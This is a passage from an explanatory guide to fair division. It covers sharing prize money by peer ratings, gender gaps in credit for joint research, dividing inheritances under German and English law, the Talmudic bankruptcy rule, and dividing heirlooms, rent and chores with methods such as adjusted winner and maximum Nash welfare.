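where "Ana/Ben" means how many times as much as Ben Ana deserves. Dev supplies the ratio for Cleo, and Cleo supplies the one for Dev. Both can compare Ana with Ben, so the rule does the calculation once with each of their answers and averages the results. Here Ben gets 1 / (1 + 4/3 + 2/3 + 1/3), or 30%. Cleo gets 20% and Dev 10%, which leaves 40% for Ana. Ben, Cleo and Dev each take a turn at receiving the remainder, and the final shares are the averages over the four rounds.

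All of this reduces to one formula for each person's share:

share = 1/4 + (*T* − *T*′)/8

For Ana, *T* is the sum of the six estimates of her share from the rounds in which someone else takes the remainder. *T*′ is the sum of the six estimates of the others' shares from the round in which she takes the remainder. With the reports above, *T* is 2.4 and *T*′ is 1.2, so her share is again 40%.

Now suppose Dev reports that the other three deserve equal amounts. In a further case, Cleo does the same for Ana, Ben and Dev.

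| Reports | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four agree on 4:3:2:1 | €400 | €300 | €200 | €100 |
| Dev rates the others equally | €354 | €304 | €242 | €100 |
| Dev and Cleo both rate the others equally | €311 | €295 | €242 | €152 |

Dev's report costs Ana €46 and earns Cleo €42, but Dev gets €100 whatever he writes. He therefore has no selfish reason to lie or to tell the truth, so a friendship or a grudge could easily decide what he reports. In the last row, he and Cleo agree to raise each other's shares, and nearly all of the increase comes out of Ana's share.

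The method also needs at least four people. With three, only one outsider can judge each pair, and de Clippel and colleagues prove that the only rule with the required properties sometimes leaves some of the money undivided. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo share the prize without Dev. Ana and Ben each rate the other two equally, while Cleo says Ana deserves twice as much as Ben. Ana gets €400, Ben €250 and Cleo €333, and €17 is left over. Two people can't use the method at all, so it won't work for the cake stall.

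Some employers already use colleagues' opinions to set pay. *Use and Design of Peer Evaluations for Bonus Allocations* describes Goldman Sachs, where managers consult peer evaluations when they set bonuses, and Agility Scales, which enters them directly into a formula. An assistant could collect such evaluations privately if everyone agreed to take part. But no formula can correct a prejudice that the whole team shares. If everyone undervalues Cleo's editing, they will all rate it too low, and the formula will underpay her.

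### Unequal credit for the same work

Uncredited work is hard to study because author lists omit the people who did it. Ross, Glennon and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem in *Women are credited less in science than men* by using university payroll records to identify 128,859 people in 9,778 research teams. They matched the teams to 39,426 articles and 7,675 patents, and counted everyone who worked on a team a year before a publication as a potential author. After adjusting for job title, days worked and differences between teams, they found that women were 13% less likely than men to be named on a given article and 58% less likely to be named on a given patent.

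The 13% gap amounts to only about 0.4 percentage points, because potential authors appeared on an average of just 3.2% of their team's articles. Before adjusting for job title, time and team, the gap was almost 2 points, so those factors account for most of the raw difference. For patents, about half of the raw difference remained after the adjustments.

The main objection is that payroll records show who worked on a team and for how long, but not what they did. Men and women with the same job title may have had different tasks. Ross and colleagues therefore also surveyed 2,660 scientists, and 43% of the women and 38% of the men said they had been left off a paper to which they had contributed. People overestimate their own contributions, so both figures are probably too high. But overestimation would explain the difference only if women did it more than men, and the studies Kinnl and colleagues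 cite suggest that men do it more.

*Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work* (Sarsons, Gërxhani and colleagues, 2021) followed 613 economists who came up for tenure, a permanent post, at leading American universities. Each additional co-authored paper was associated with a 7.4% increase in a man's probability of tenure but only a 4.7% increase in a woman's. Among economists who wrote most of their papers alone, men and women with papers of similar quality had similar tenure rates.

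The CVs can't show whether the women had contributed less to the joint papers, so the researchers ran an experiment in which they knew each person's contribution. Men and women took a quiz separately, and 506 other participants predicted their scores on a second one. Among participants who saw individual scores on the first maths quiz, predictions for men and women did not differ significantly. Those who saw only the combined score of a man and a woman predicted that the woman would score 0.24 points lower out of 5.

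That prediction wasn't far off on average, since men had scored 0.21 points higher in maths, but it was unfair to every woman who had done as well as the man she was paired with. Women had scored 0.24 points higher in grammar, yet participants who saw combined scores gave women no significant advantage. After learning the averages for each sex, participants overcorrected and predicted a gap of about 0.8 points. In a second experiment, 479 recruiters chose candidates from joint scores. They showed no overall preference, but female recruiters favoured women, and male recruiters favoured men in one of the two tasks. The unequal credit seems to depend on the task and on who is judging.

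The more recent *Gender gap in returns to publications* (Śpiewanowski, Stetsyuk and Talavera, 2026) examined the salaries of 32,694 academics at American public universities and found no robust difference in how much men's and women's pay rose with their publications. Women did gain more than men from solo papers and less from having a large network of co-authors. These findings make it hard to defend a general claim that women lose money on every joint paper. They don't refute the tenure result, because pay and tenure are separate decisions and people who left after being refused tenure may be missing from the salary data.

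The penalty in the quiz experiment disappeared when participants could see individual scores. An assistant can likewise leave less room for guesses based on a name or job title by listing who did what before anyone mentions percentages.

### Money, authorship and thanks

A team may also be dividing several things at once, and it needn't use the same criterion for all of them. Prize money, like rent, has to be divided into exact shares. A contract can set those shares in advance, even if the work turns out differently than expected.

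Authorship is more like a threshold than a share. *Attribution of credit in acknowledgements* (Salandra, Miraldo and Criscuolo, 2026) summarises the usual standard in medicine: an author must contribute substantially, help to draft or revise the text, and agree to be accountable for it. Someone who meets the standard is an author even if they did far less than the others, although the team may still need to settle the order of names. Because authors answer for the work, a team shouldn't offer authorship as compensation for a smaller payment. Being paid for 200 hours of analysis also doesn't cancel a research assistant's claim to be an author.

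Thanks are not a limited resource, so a team can thank everyone who helped, but teams still forget people. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, asks anyone updating a review to acknowledge earlier authors who have left. Salandra and colleagues examined 2,091 reviews and found that 40% of those that should have thanked earlier authors left out at least one. Gender made no difference to who was left out. Non-White contributors were more likely to be left out, mainly in reviews from Asia, South America and Africa. But 88% of the missing people came from reviews that thanked none of the earlier authors, which suggests carelessness more than deliberate exclusion. An assistant could catch most of these omissions by comparing the author lists of the two versions.

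### What an assistant can learn from the files

Software teams keep a commit log, which lists each saved change with a name, a date and the lines affected. Shared documents have a similar edit history. An assistant with access to these records can establish that Cleo worked on the project in March or that Dev rewrote the introduction after the first draft. This can settle an argument about whether someone took part at all.

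A log of changes can misstate how much each person did. Suppose Ana runs a tool that reformats 5,000 lines of code, while Ben spends three days finding a fault and fixes it by changing one line. Counting lines would give Ana 99.98% of the credit. The log can also name the wrong person or leave someone out. Two people working at one computer may save everything under one account, and Ana may have pasted in a chapter that Ben wrote elsewhere. If a coding assistant wrote the program, the log may list only the person who ran the assistant.

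Other work isn't recorded in the files, such as suggesting the central idea over lunch, talking the team out of a bad plan or spending a week training a new member. Respondents in Ross and colleagues' study often described contributions that others had not known about or had ignored. A percentage calculated from the files could therefore repeat those omissions and make them look objective.

The files are still a good place to start a list of tasks. An assistant can then ask each party what the others did that the list leaves out, before asking what they did themselves. If Ben is the only one in the conversation, the assistant should label the additions as his account and suggest that he show Ana the list before they discuss shares.

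## Need, earlier gifts and promises in dividing an estate

Siblings dividing an inheritance often disagree about who did the most for their parents, much as colleagues disagree about credit. They may also want unequal shares because one of them needs the money more than the rest, or because another received some of it years ago.

Suppose a widowed father dies and leaves €300,000, after debts, to three adult children. Marta cared for him in his last years. Nils has a disability. Some time ago, their father gave Olga €60,000 towards a house.

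| | Marta | Nils | Olga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | €100,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Counting Olga's gift | €120,000 | €120,000 | €60,000 |
| Paying €40,000 for care first | €126,667 | €86,667 | €86,667 |
| Doing both | €146,667 | €106,667 | €46,667 |

To count the gift, the family adds Olga's €60,000 back to the estate, which makes €360,000, and divides by three. Each child's share is €120,000, but Olga has already received half of hers. To pay for the care, the family first gives Marta €40,000 and then divides the remaining €260,000 equally.

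In the third row, Marta gets €40,000 more than the others but €26,667 more than under an equal split, because a third of the payment comes out of her own share. If the family wants her to have €140,000, it has to set aside €60,000 for her. "Give Marta an extra €40,000" could mean either arrangement, so an assistant should show the resulting shares.

The siblings could also disagree about how to value the gift. Suppose Olga's €60,000 bought a part of the house that is now worth €150,000. Counting the gift at today's value would give Marta and Nils €150,000 each and Olga nothing. Olga could object that she took the risk of prices falling, and her siblings could reply that they were never given €60,000 to invest.

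Nils's share ranges from €86,667 to €120,000 depending only on what his sisters did or received, and his disability doesn't affect it in any row.

### What counts as a need

A need-based split sets each party's share by what that party needs. Mendez and Kampik's test is that everyone gets at least what they need, and its strict version is that everyone gets exactly that. Neither version is enough to divide an estate. If the children need €120,000 from a €300,000 estate, the strict version leaves €180,000 undivided, and the looser one doesn't determine who gets it. If they need €400,000, both versions are impossible. A family therefore has to add a second rule, such as paying for needs first and sharing the rest equally.

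Needs are different from preferences. Olga may want a sailing boat more than Nils wants a ramp at his front door, but he can't leave the house alone without the ramp. Income is only a clue to need, since Nils might earn more than either sister and still run short after paying for help at home. Compensation for past disadvantage is also separate from need. If their father paid for Olga's degree and told Marta to get a job, Marta may have a claim for what she missed even if she is now the richest of the three, but a need-based split would give her nothing for it.

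The main argument for need is that money does more good for someone who lacks something important. €20,000 might pay for a bathroom that Nils can use without help, while Olga would add it to her savings. Need is also a better criterion for dividing an inheritance than for dividing a holiday bill. None of these children earned their father's savings, whereas Cleo could object that Ana had no claim on her salary. He was also Nils's father rather than just a friend, so he might well have gone on paying for help if he had lived.

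One objection is that somebody has to judge the needs. Nils knows his own costs best, but he gains from a high estimate and his sisters from a low one. A doctor or care assessor could supply some of the figures but couldn't settle whether a yearly holiday with a paid carer is a need.

The reason for a need can matter too, as it did for Ana's low income. If Nils had lost €120,000 by gambling, Marta could fairly ask why she should cover his losses. But if Marta has a small pension because she cut her working hours to look after her father, she may have saved him the cost of a nursing home and left more for the other heirs.

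It is also unclear how far one sibling's need should reduce the others' shares. If Nils's lifetime costs came to €300,000, paying for needs first would leave his sisters with nothing. Marta and Olga might agree that he should get more but still think the state should pay most of the cost of a disability. A family could limit the effect by guaranteeing each child a minimum share, such as half an equal share.

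To apply the criterion, the family would have to know what Nils's disability costs, how much insurance and public benefits cover, and how long the costs will last. It would also have to know whether an inheritance would end any of his benefits, and whether Marta or Olga has needs that she hasn't mentioned. If Nils pays €500 a month himself, setting aside enough for ten years would take €60,000, ignoring interest and inflation, so he would get €140,000 and his sisters €80,000 each. Setting aside enough for thirty years would take €180,000, so he would get €220,000 and his sisters €40,000 each. An assistant can't tell from the word "disability" which estimate is closer, and some disabilities involve no extra costs.

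### What the law settles first

The children can't simply pick a row of the table, because the law fixes much of the division in advance. German and English law do this very differently.

In Germany, a valid will takes priority over the default rules, according to the European e-Justice Portal's official factsheet *Succession*. The father must have written it entirely by hand and signed it, or made it with a notary. A will typed or dictated without a notary is invalid. Without a valid will, his children inherit equal shares. If his wife had survived him, she would have taken half under the usual property rules for married couples, leaving €50,000 for each child.

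A German parent can disinherit a child, but the child can then claim a "compulsory portion" in money, worth half of their statutory share according to Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2005). The child's own wealth does not affect this fraction. If the father left everything to Nils because of his disability, Marta and Olga could each demand €50,000, leaving aside the gift and the care, and Nils would keep €200,000.

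English parents have much more freedom. The UK Supreme Court's 2017 judgment in *Ilott v The Blue Cross* explains that people may leave their assets however they wish and that no relative has an automatic share. However, a court can change the result if a will or the default rules fail to make reasonable financial provision for certain people. The *Inheritance (Provision for Family and Dependants) Act 1975* lists what the court must consider, including the applicant's financial needs and any disability. If the father left everything to a charity, Nils might win something in an English court, while Olga, who has a house and a good job, probably would not. In Germany, both could claim the same compulsory portion.

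Neither country's default rules provide for stepchildren. The Which? consumer guide *Intestacy rules* says that in England and Wales adopted and biological children rank equally, but stepchildren and unmarried partners receive nothing. If Marta were a stepdaughter and there were no will, years of care would not make her an heir.

In Germany, the executor divides the estate if the father appointed one. Otherwise the heirs do it together. They can ask a notary to help, and if they still can't agree, they have to go to court. Debts must be paid before the estate is divided. An executor must follow a valid will even if it seems unfair, but heirs who all agree can usually depart from it. The father could therefore have chosen a need-based split on his own, but his children can now adopt one only if they all consent. An assistant needs to know early on where the parent lived and whether there is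 a will.

### Gifts and care in German law

The second and third rows of the table follow methods in the German Civil Code, which the Federal Ministry of Justice publishes in English. These methods apply when children inherit under the default rules, and usually when a will gives them the same proportions. An "advancement" (money that sets a child up in life) counts against that child's share unless the parent said otherwise when giving it. Most other gifts count only if the parent said so at the time. Olga's €60,000 could fall into either category, so the family should look for a letter or a note on the bank transfer. Each heir must also tell the others about such gifts if asked.

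The Code values a gift as of the date the parent made it, so the later rise in house prices would not reduce Olga's share. She would also never have to pay back any excess. If she had received €180,000, the combined total would be €480,000 and an equal share would be €160,000. She would keep the extra €20,000 and take nothing from the estate, and Marta and Nils would get €150,000 each.

For care, the Code requires only an amount that is fair given how long the care lasted, how much work it involved and how large the estate is. A regional court in Munich had to set this amount in a case between three brothers whose mother had left about €400,000 (LG München I, *Erbrechtlicher Ausgleichsanspruch wegen lebzeitiger Pflege der Erblasserin*, 2025). The son who had cared for her had kept a log of his hours, which a witness confirmed. He had spent about 46 hours a month on her care in 2014 and 71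 a month in the last months of her life in 2019.

The judge estimated that this had saved at least €2,000 a month in nursing-home costs, or €128,000 in all. Paying a helper €14 an hour would have cost only about €45,000. The judge settled on €1,000 a month, rising to €1,500 for the last six months, which came to €67,000. The judge then subtracted the €16,000 that the health insurer had already paid the son, leaving €51,000. At €1,000 a month, Marta's €40,000 would correspond to 40 months of care.

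The court disregarded the son's work before 2014 because his mother had no savings then for it to preserve. On this reasoning, the payment depends on how much the carer saved for the heirs, and neither effort nor need is enough. The mother lost a means-tested benefit after inheriting from her sister in 2013, and Nils faces the same risk.

The court also ruled out any award above €66,717, half of another brother's share, because that brother must not end up with less than his compulsory portion. But if the award is deducted from the estate before the estate is divided, as the Code prescribes, €66,717 would cost each brother only about €22,000. The limit therefore seems stricter than necessary to protect his compulsory portion.

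### What parents choose

Most American parents who write a will plan to treat their children equally, but the share who don't has grown. In a long-running national survey of people over 50, the share of parents with a will and more than one child who planned unequal bequests rose from about 27% in 1995 to more than 36% in 2014 (Francesconi, Pollak and Tabasso, 2023, *Unequal bequests*).

Family relationships seem to explain much of the inequality. About 62% of parents with both stepchildren and biological children planned unequal shares, compared with 26% of those with only biological children. Unequal plans were also more common among parents who had lost contact with a child (53%) than among those in regular contact with all their children (23%). Some of that second gap probably reflects other differences between the families. When the researchers followed the same parents over time, losing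 contact with a child lowered the chance of an equal plan by only about 8 percentage points, while gaining a stepchild lowered it by 16.

Plans can change before a parent dies. According to relatives, 52% of the people who died with a will and more than one child had divided their estates unequally. Among those who were widowed, only 29% had. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how children fare, since a married parent may leave most of the estate to the surviving spouse.

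Economists have suggested that parents leave more to poorer children out of altruism, or more to helpful children in exchange for care. Francesconi and colleagues describe some evidence for both. In an earlier American study, over 92% of mothers planned equal bequests, but unequal plans were more common when the children's incomes differed widely or the mother was in poor health. In Sweden, children who gave a parent more support received larger bequests than their siblings. An assistant can't conclude from these findings that the parents' reasons were good, or infer what Marta's father wanted.

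Another theory is that equal bequests are so common because children may take a smaller share as a sign that their parent loved them less. Marta and Olga could agree that Nils needs more money and still be hurt by a will that gives him more. A parent who wants to take need into account might therefore do well to explain the reason to all three children.

Many parents never write down their wishes. Of the people in the survey who died, 38% left no will. Legal scholars think procrastination is a likely reason, so a child who says "Dad didn't make a will because he wanted us to share equally" may be wrong.

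### When promises exceed the estate

A parent may also promise the children more than there is to share. The legal effect depends on the kind of promise. If the parent borrowed money from the children, the estate must repay those debts before anyone inherits. A spoken promise of an inheritance does not count as a will in Germany, although English courts sometimes enforce one if a child gave something up because of it. The children may still want to honour such promises even when the law doesn't require it. If there is too little money to meet every claim, they face what economists call a claims problem.

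*Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* (Aumann and Maschler, 1985) studies an example from the Babylonian Talmud, an ancient collection of Jewish law and debate. A man dies owing 100, 200 and 300 to three creditors. The Talmud gives the division for an estate of 200 but not the rule behind it. The division of the larger estate in the table follows the rule that Aumann and Maschler propose.

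| | Estate of 200 | Estate of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to claims | 33.3 / 66.7 / 100 | 66.7 / 133.3 / 200 |
| Equal awards, up to each claim | 66.7 / 66.7 / 66.7 | 100 / 150 / 150 |
| Talmudic division | 50 / 75 / 75 | 50 / 125 / 225 |

Modern law often uses the proportional split, which treats every euro of debt alike. It works well for loans, where each claim records money that someone handed over. It is less suitable for promises, because a careless promise can reduce the other parties' shares. If the father had promised the third person 600 instead of 300, that person's share of the 200 would rise from 100 to 133.3, and the first person's would fall to 22.2. Under the other two rules, everyone's share would stay the same.

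The equal awards rule gives each creditor the same amount, rather than the same fraction of their claim, except that nobody gets more than they are owed. The medieval scholar Maimonides adopted this rule. It favors people with small claims. If an estate of 400 is divided among creditors owed 100, 200 and 300, the first is paid in full, the second gets 150, and the third also gets 150, half of what they are owed.

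The 50/75/75 division puzzled scholars for centuries, and one of them suspected a copying error. Aumann and Maschler explain it with another passage, in which two people hold a garment. The first claims all of it and the second claims half. The second therefore concedes half the garment to the first, and they contest only the other half. They split that half equally, so the first gets three quarters of the garment and the second gets one quarter.

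The same reasoning works for any two of the three creditors. The first and second receive 125 between them. The first claims only 100 and so concedes 25 to the second, who concedes nothing because a claim of 200 covers the whole 125. They split the contested 100 equally, so the first gets 50 and the second gets 50 plus the conceded 25, or 75. The first and third creditors also get 50 and 75. The second and third receive 150 between them, and each claims all of it, so they get 75 each. Aumann and Maschler prove that every claims problem has exactly one division that passes this test for every pair.

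An easier way to calculate this is to share the money equally until the creditor with the smallest claim has received half of that claim. Here that takes 150, or 50 each. The other two share the next 50 and reach 75 each. If there is more money, the second creditor also stops at half of their claim, and the third continues alone until everyone has half. After that, the rule works in reverse and shares out the losses in the same way. *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors* describes glass vessels, designed by the political scientist Marek Kaminski, that divide liquid poured into them according to this rule.

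Aumann and Maschler suggest that people who get less than half their claim write off the debt and are glad of whatever they receive, while people who get more than half think about what they have lost. This is a plausible guess, but their evidence comes from legal texts, not experiments. Oddly, the rule also gives the first creditor 50 whether the estate is 150 or 450, and that creditor might reasonably ask why they get none of the extra 300.

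Some authorities rejected the comparison with the garment because the two claims to it can't both be valid, whereas all three debts are valid. The same distinction is useful in families. If the children disagree about what their father promised, splitting the contested part equally is a natural compromise. The case for proportional shares or equal awards is stronger if he put every promise in writing, because then the promises aren't in dispute.

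A family could apply the same rules to needs that exceed the estate, but the rules suit needs less well than debts. A creditor who receives half the money is half repaid, while half the price of a stairlift may be no use to Nils. Paying for one sibling's most urgent need in full might then do more good than paying a fraction of everyone's.

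## Dividing heirlooms and chores that people value differently

Suppose Sara and Tom have settled how to divide their mother's money but still have to divide her piano, clock, painting and ring. Each of them spreads 100 points over the four items to show how much they want each one.

| | Piano | Clock | Painting | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sara | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Tom | 30 | 10 | 40 | 20 |

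There are six ways to give Sara and Tom two items each, and some are much better than others. If Sara takes the painting and the ring, she gets 30 of her points and Tom gets 40 of his. If they swap piles, she gets 70 and he gets 60, so both are far better off. The swap helps them both only because their tastes differ. If they had assigned identical points, whatever one gained the other would lose.

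People can miss these gains by being careful. Nautilus describes John, who prefers vanilla, and Jane, who prefers chocolate, sharing a cake that is half of each. If John has to cut the cake without knowing what Jane likes, he will put the same amount of each flavour in both pieces, because otherwise he could lose all the vanilla. Each gets half the cake, but John could have had all the vanilla and Jane all the chocolate.

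An assistant can avoid this by asking both people what they want before anyone proposes a division. It should also suggest that they find out roughly what the items would sell for. If the painting turns out to be worth €40,000, Sara will wish she had given it more than 20 points.

### Five guarantees

Researchers have defined several guarantees for cases like this. The last two in the table are weaker versions for items that can't be divided.

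| Guarantee | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | No party prefers another party's share to their own | Sara values her pile at 70 and Tom's at 30, and Tom values his at 60 and hers at 40 |
| Fair-share guarantee | Each of *n* parties gets at least 1/*n* of the total by their own valuation | One of three heirs values her share at 35 out of 100, even if she values her brother's at 60 |
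| Equitable | All parties value their own shares equally highly | Both siblings value their own share at 55 |
| Envy-free up to one item (EF1) | Any envy would disappear if one item left the envied pile | One sibling gets three identical chairs and the other gets two |
| Maximin share | Each party gets at least what they could secure by sorting the items into *n* piles and choosing last | Three heirs share five identical lamps, and each gets at least one |

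With two parties, envy-freeness and the fair-share guarantee are equivalent, because if Sara values her own pile at 50 points or more, she must value Tom's at 50 or less. With three or more parties, envy-freeness is stricter, as the example of the heir with 35 points shows.

Giving Sara the piano and the clock passes both tests, but it isn't equitable because one sibling scores 70 and the other 60. None of the 16 ways of dividing the four items without splitting any of them would give the siblings equal scores.

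That may not matter much, because a division can give both people equal scores and still be bad. *Adjusted Winner* (Bredereck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each party values their own share at 46 points but would rather have the other's. Equitability also depends on comparing Sara's points with Tom's, and a point is only a hundredth of the total value each person places on the items. If Tom has little interest in any of the furniture, his 60 points may mean less to him than the ring means to Sara.

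*Making the World Fairer* (Shah, 2017) introduces EF1 with the example of two people who want a single diamond, which makes an envy-free division impossible. EF1 allows one person to envy another if removing some single item from the other's share would end the envy. This is easy to achieve, because taking turns choosing always produces such a division, but it can allow a lot of inequality. If Sara gets a house and a fork and Tom gets a spoon, the division qualifies because without the house Sara would have only the fork. A stricter version called EFX requires the envy to disappear whichever item is removed, so Tom would have to get the fork as well. He would still have good reason to complain, and only money could really make up the difference.

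Even EFX is not always possible. *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026) proves that for any group of four or more people, some sets of chores have no EFX division. As of June 2026, mathematicians had shown that an EFX division of goods always exists for three people, but the question was open for larger groups.

### Multiplying the values

*Spliddit* (Goldman and Procaccia, 2014) describes the original algorithm that the website of the same name used to divide goods. Each person spread 1,000 points over the items. The site looked first for an envy-free division. If there was none, it looked for one that met the fair-share guarantee, and if that failed too, for one that gave everyone their maximin share. Among the divisions that met the first of these standards that could be met, it chose the one that gave people the most points in total.

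In January 2016 a user wrote to the site about dividing more than 30 pieces of furniture with his three brothers. He had tested it with three people and five items, each worth 200 points to everyone. One person got three items and the others got one each. The algorithm had worked as designed, because everyone received at least their maximin share of one item and every division had the same total value of 1,000 points. But a more even division was possible, with two items each for two people and one for the third.

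Spliddit switched that May to maximum Nash welfare. The method multiplies the values that the parties place on their own shares and picks the division with the largest product. In the user's test, giving one person three items and the others one each produces 600 × 200 × 200, or 24 million. Giving two people two items each and the third person one produces 400 × 400 × 200, or 32 million. For Sara and Tom, the best product is 70 × 60 = 4,200, when she gets the piano and the clock. The second-best division, in which Sara gets only the piano, scores 3,500.

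*The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) explains why the method appeals to researchers. The method is a compromise between raising the total and helping whoever has least. For example, giving the clock to Tom would raise his score by 17% but cut Sara's by 29%, so the product would fall. The size of a person's numbers also doesn't affect the result. If Tom doubled all his points, every product would double, and the same division would still have the highest product.

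The paper's main result is that the method always produces a division that is both EF1 and Pareto optimal. These properties are easy to achieve separately but hard to achieve together. The method also gave everyone their full maximin share in more than 95% of 1,281 real cases from Spliddit. The paper won the Game Theory Society's Kalai Prize in 2024.

Finding the largest product can take a lot of computation, but families rarely have enough heirlooms for that to matter. *Don't Try This at Home* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah) reports that 68% of 5,295 goods divisions on Spliddit involved three people and 28% involved two. About 63% had exactly six items, perhaps because many visitors were just trying the site out. Three people can divide six items in only 729 ways, so an assistant that can run code can check them all.

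The division with the largest product isn't always the one people would call fairest. Suppose Sara and Tom were dividing a car, a boat and a tent instead. Both give the car 60 points. Sara gives the boat 30 and the tent 10, while Tom gives the boat 10 and the tent 30. If Sara gets the car and the boat, the scores are 90 and 30 and the product is 2,700. If she gets only the car, the scores are 60 and 40 and the product is 2,400. *Almost Envy-Freeness with General Valuations* (2017) discusses a similar case and recommends raising the lower score first, which would give Tom both the boat and the tent. For two people who want every item at least a little, this always gives an EFX division with no Pareto improvement. Most people would probably prefer 60 and 40 too. But this method again requires comparing one person's points with the other's, which maximizing the product does not.

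Taking turns doesn't require anyone to assign points, and it gives Sara and Tom the same result whoever goes first. It works less well when people rank the items in the same order but differ in how strongly they feel. Suppose Eva gives a car, a desk, a lamp and a rug 40, 25, 20 and 15 points, and Finn gives them 70, 12, 10 and 8. If Eva chooses first, she gets 60 points and Finn gets 20. If Finn chooses first, he gets 80 and she gets 40. Maximum Nash welfare gives Finn the car and Eva everything else, so he gets 70 and she gets 60. Taking turns is fine for a box of kitchenware, but an assistant should first ask whether anyone badly wants a particular item.

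### Adjusted winner

Two people can divide things more equally if they are willing to share one item. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed a method for this called adjusted winner, which NYU's *Adjusted Winner* website explains with worked examples.

First, each item goes to whoever gave it more points. Sara gets the piano and the clock, and Tom gets the painting and the ring, so they stand at 70 and 60. Sara is ahead, so she has to give something up. For each of her items, divide her points by Tom's. The piano comes to 50/30, or 1.67, and the clock to 20/10, or 2. The item with the lower ratio moves first, because Tom gains more from it for every point that Sara loses. If a fraction *f* of the piano moves to Tom, the scores are equal when

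70 − 50*f* = 60 + 30*f*

so *f* is one eighth, and both end up with 63.75 points. If they shared the clock instead, Tom would need a third of it, and both would have only 63.33.

The result is equitable and envy-free, and no other division would make one person better off without making the other worse off. At most one item ever needs splitting, but nobody can tell in advance which one. If it's a piano, Sara could keep it and pay Tom an eighth of its price, or €500 if it would sell for €4,000. This works only if €500 means as much to Tom as an eighth of the piano.

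Bredereck and colleagues propose selling an item that the parties can't split. If the clock would sell for a sum that both siblings value at 14 points, Sara could take 12 points' worth and Tom 2, leaving each with 62. Compared with the original split of 70 and 60, Sara would lose 8 points and Tom would gain 2. Many siblings would rather accept the small inequality and keep the clock in the family.

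Unequal claims are easy to include. If their mother's will gave Sara two thirds of her belongings and Tom one third, Sara's score should be twice his. Moving the ring to her makes the scores exactly 80 and 40, so no item has to be split.

The points for separate items also have to add up to what the items are worth together. A piano and its stool are worth more together than apart, so they should count as one item. Some things shouldn't be on the list at all, such as custody of a child, who has to live with the result but has no points to assign. In one of NYU's examples, Bob and Carol are divorcing and assign points to custody of their son, alimony and the house. Carol wins sole custody, Bob gets his way on alimony and keeps 60% of the house, and both score 69 points.

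### Lying about what you want

Adjusted winner can reward people who lie about their tastes. In another of NYU's examples, Carol gives a Matisse 75 points and a Picasso 25, and Bob does the reverse. If both are honest, each gets their favourite painting and 75 points. But if Carol knows Bob's figures, she can claim to value the Matisse at only 26. She still wins it, since Bob gave it 25, but she appears to be far behind, so Bob has to give her about a third of the Picasso to even things up. Carol ends up with about 83 of her true points and Bob with 50.

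If both try this trick, it backfires. Bob would claim to value the Picasso at 26 and the Matisse at 74. He would then win the Matisse and Carol the Picasso, so each would get the painting they wanted less, worth only 25 points to them.

NYU considers such lies impractical because they require precise knowledge of the other person's points, and says an honest party always gets at least half of what they value. But siblings may know each other's tastes well, and falling from 75 points to 50 is a real loss. An assistant that collects the points should keep each person's points private until both have finished.

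The assistant could also ask each person to say only yes or no to each item. *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*, by Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, shows that maximum Nash welfare is then truthful, fair and efficient. No method is all three when people can assign any points they like, as was already known. The drawback of yes-or-no answers is that Sara would say yes to both the piano and the ring, and nobody would learn that she wants the piano five times as much.

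### Dividing the family silver

A larger family can share indivisible items by dividing the chances of getting them. *The Fair and Efficient Division of the Winsor Family Silver* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1990) describes how eight grandchildren divided a collection of silver heirlooms without paying one another, which they would have found distasteful.

Each grandchild had a fixed amount of an artificial currency and stated how much they wanted the disputed pieces. The procedure then calculated what each would buy in a market for chances at the pieces, so one might get a 60% chance of a teapot and another the remaining 40%. Because the currency was artificial, a rich grandchild could not use their wealth to outbid a poor one.

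The prices worked as in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding low doesn't reduce what the winner pays, so people have less reason to hide how much they want an item. Most of the grandchildren did not fully understand the procedure, but the family regarded the result as equitable. One of the two researchers, John Winsor Pratt, shares the family's name, so this assessment is not quite independent. It still suggests that relatives can accept a method they don't fully understand. They may be less accepting if they have a 60% chance of getting the teapot and don't get it.

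### Rooms at different prices

Money makes envy-freeness much easier to achieve, because a low price can make up for a bad room. According to Shah, people had used Spliddit to settle more than 35,000 divisions by 2017, including over 25,000 about rent. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo move into a flat together for €1,200 a month. Each divides the rent among the rooms according to what they think each room is worth.

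| | Balcony room | Garden room | Box room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | €600 | €400 | €200 |
| Ben | €450 | €450 | €300 |
| Cleo | €500 | €400 | €300 |
| Price | €540 | €390 | €270 |

If every room cost €400, Ana and Cleo would both want the balcony room. The algorithm raises the price of any room that too many people want and lowers the others until each person is content with a different room. The last row shows one of several sets of prices that achieve this. At those prices, Ana takes the balcony room, Ben the garden room and Cleo the box room. All three pay less than they said their room was worth, and none would gain by switching.

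However, Ana earns €2,000 a month and Cleo earns €6,000, so Ana would spend 27% of her income on the most expensive room and Cleo would spend 4.5% of hers on the cheapest. Each person's figures must add up to the full rent, so Ana has no way to say she can't afford €540. Shah mentions that users asked for a way to enter limited budgets. An assistant shouldn't present envy-free prices as the whole answer until it has asked what each person can afford.

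### Chores

With chores, unlike heirlooms, the aim is to give people the ones they mind least. Suppose Pia and Quinn live together and have 12 hours of housework a week. Each divides 100 points among the chores, giving more points to the ones they dislike more.

| | Cooking | Laundry | Bathroom | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Pia's dislike | 60 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Quinn's dislike | 30 | 20 | 35 | 15 |

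If Pia cooks and Quinn does everything else, each works six hours. Pia's burden is 60 points and Quinn's is 70. If they swap, each still works six hours, but Pia's burden falls to 40 and Quinn's to 30. A couple that compared only the hours would have no reason to prefer either arrangement.

Spliddit's chore tool goes further and divides chores so that everyone dislikes their share equally. Quinn would cook and do two of every seven loads of laundry, giving him and Pia a burden of 35.7 each. But he would work 6 hours 51 minutes a week and Pia 5 hours 9 minutes. He may reasonably object to losing free time, which he probably didn't count when asked how much he disliked each chore. They can also both measure hours, but they can't check each other's points. For these two, equal hours with burdens of 40 and 30 seems easier to defend.

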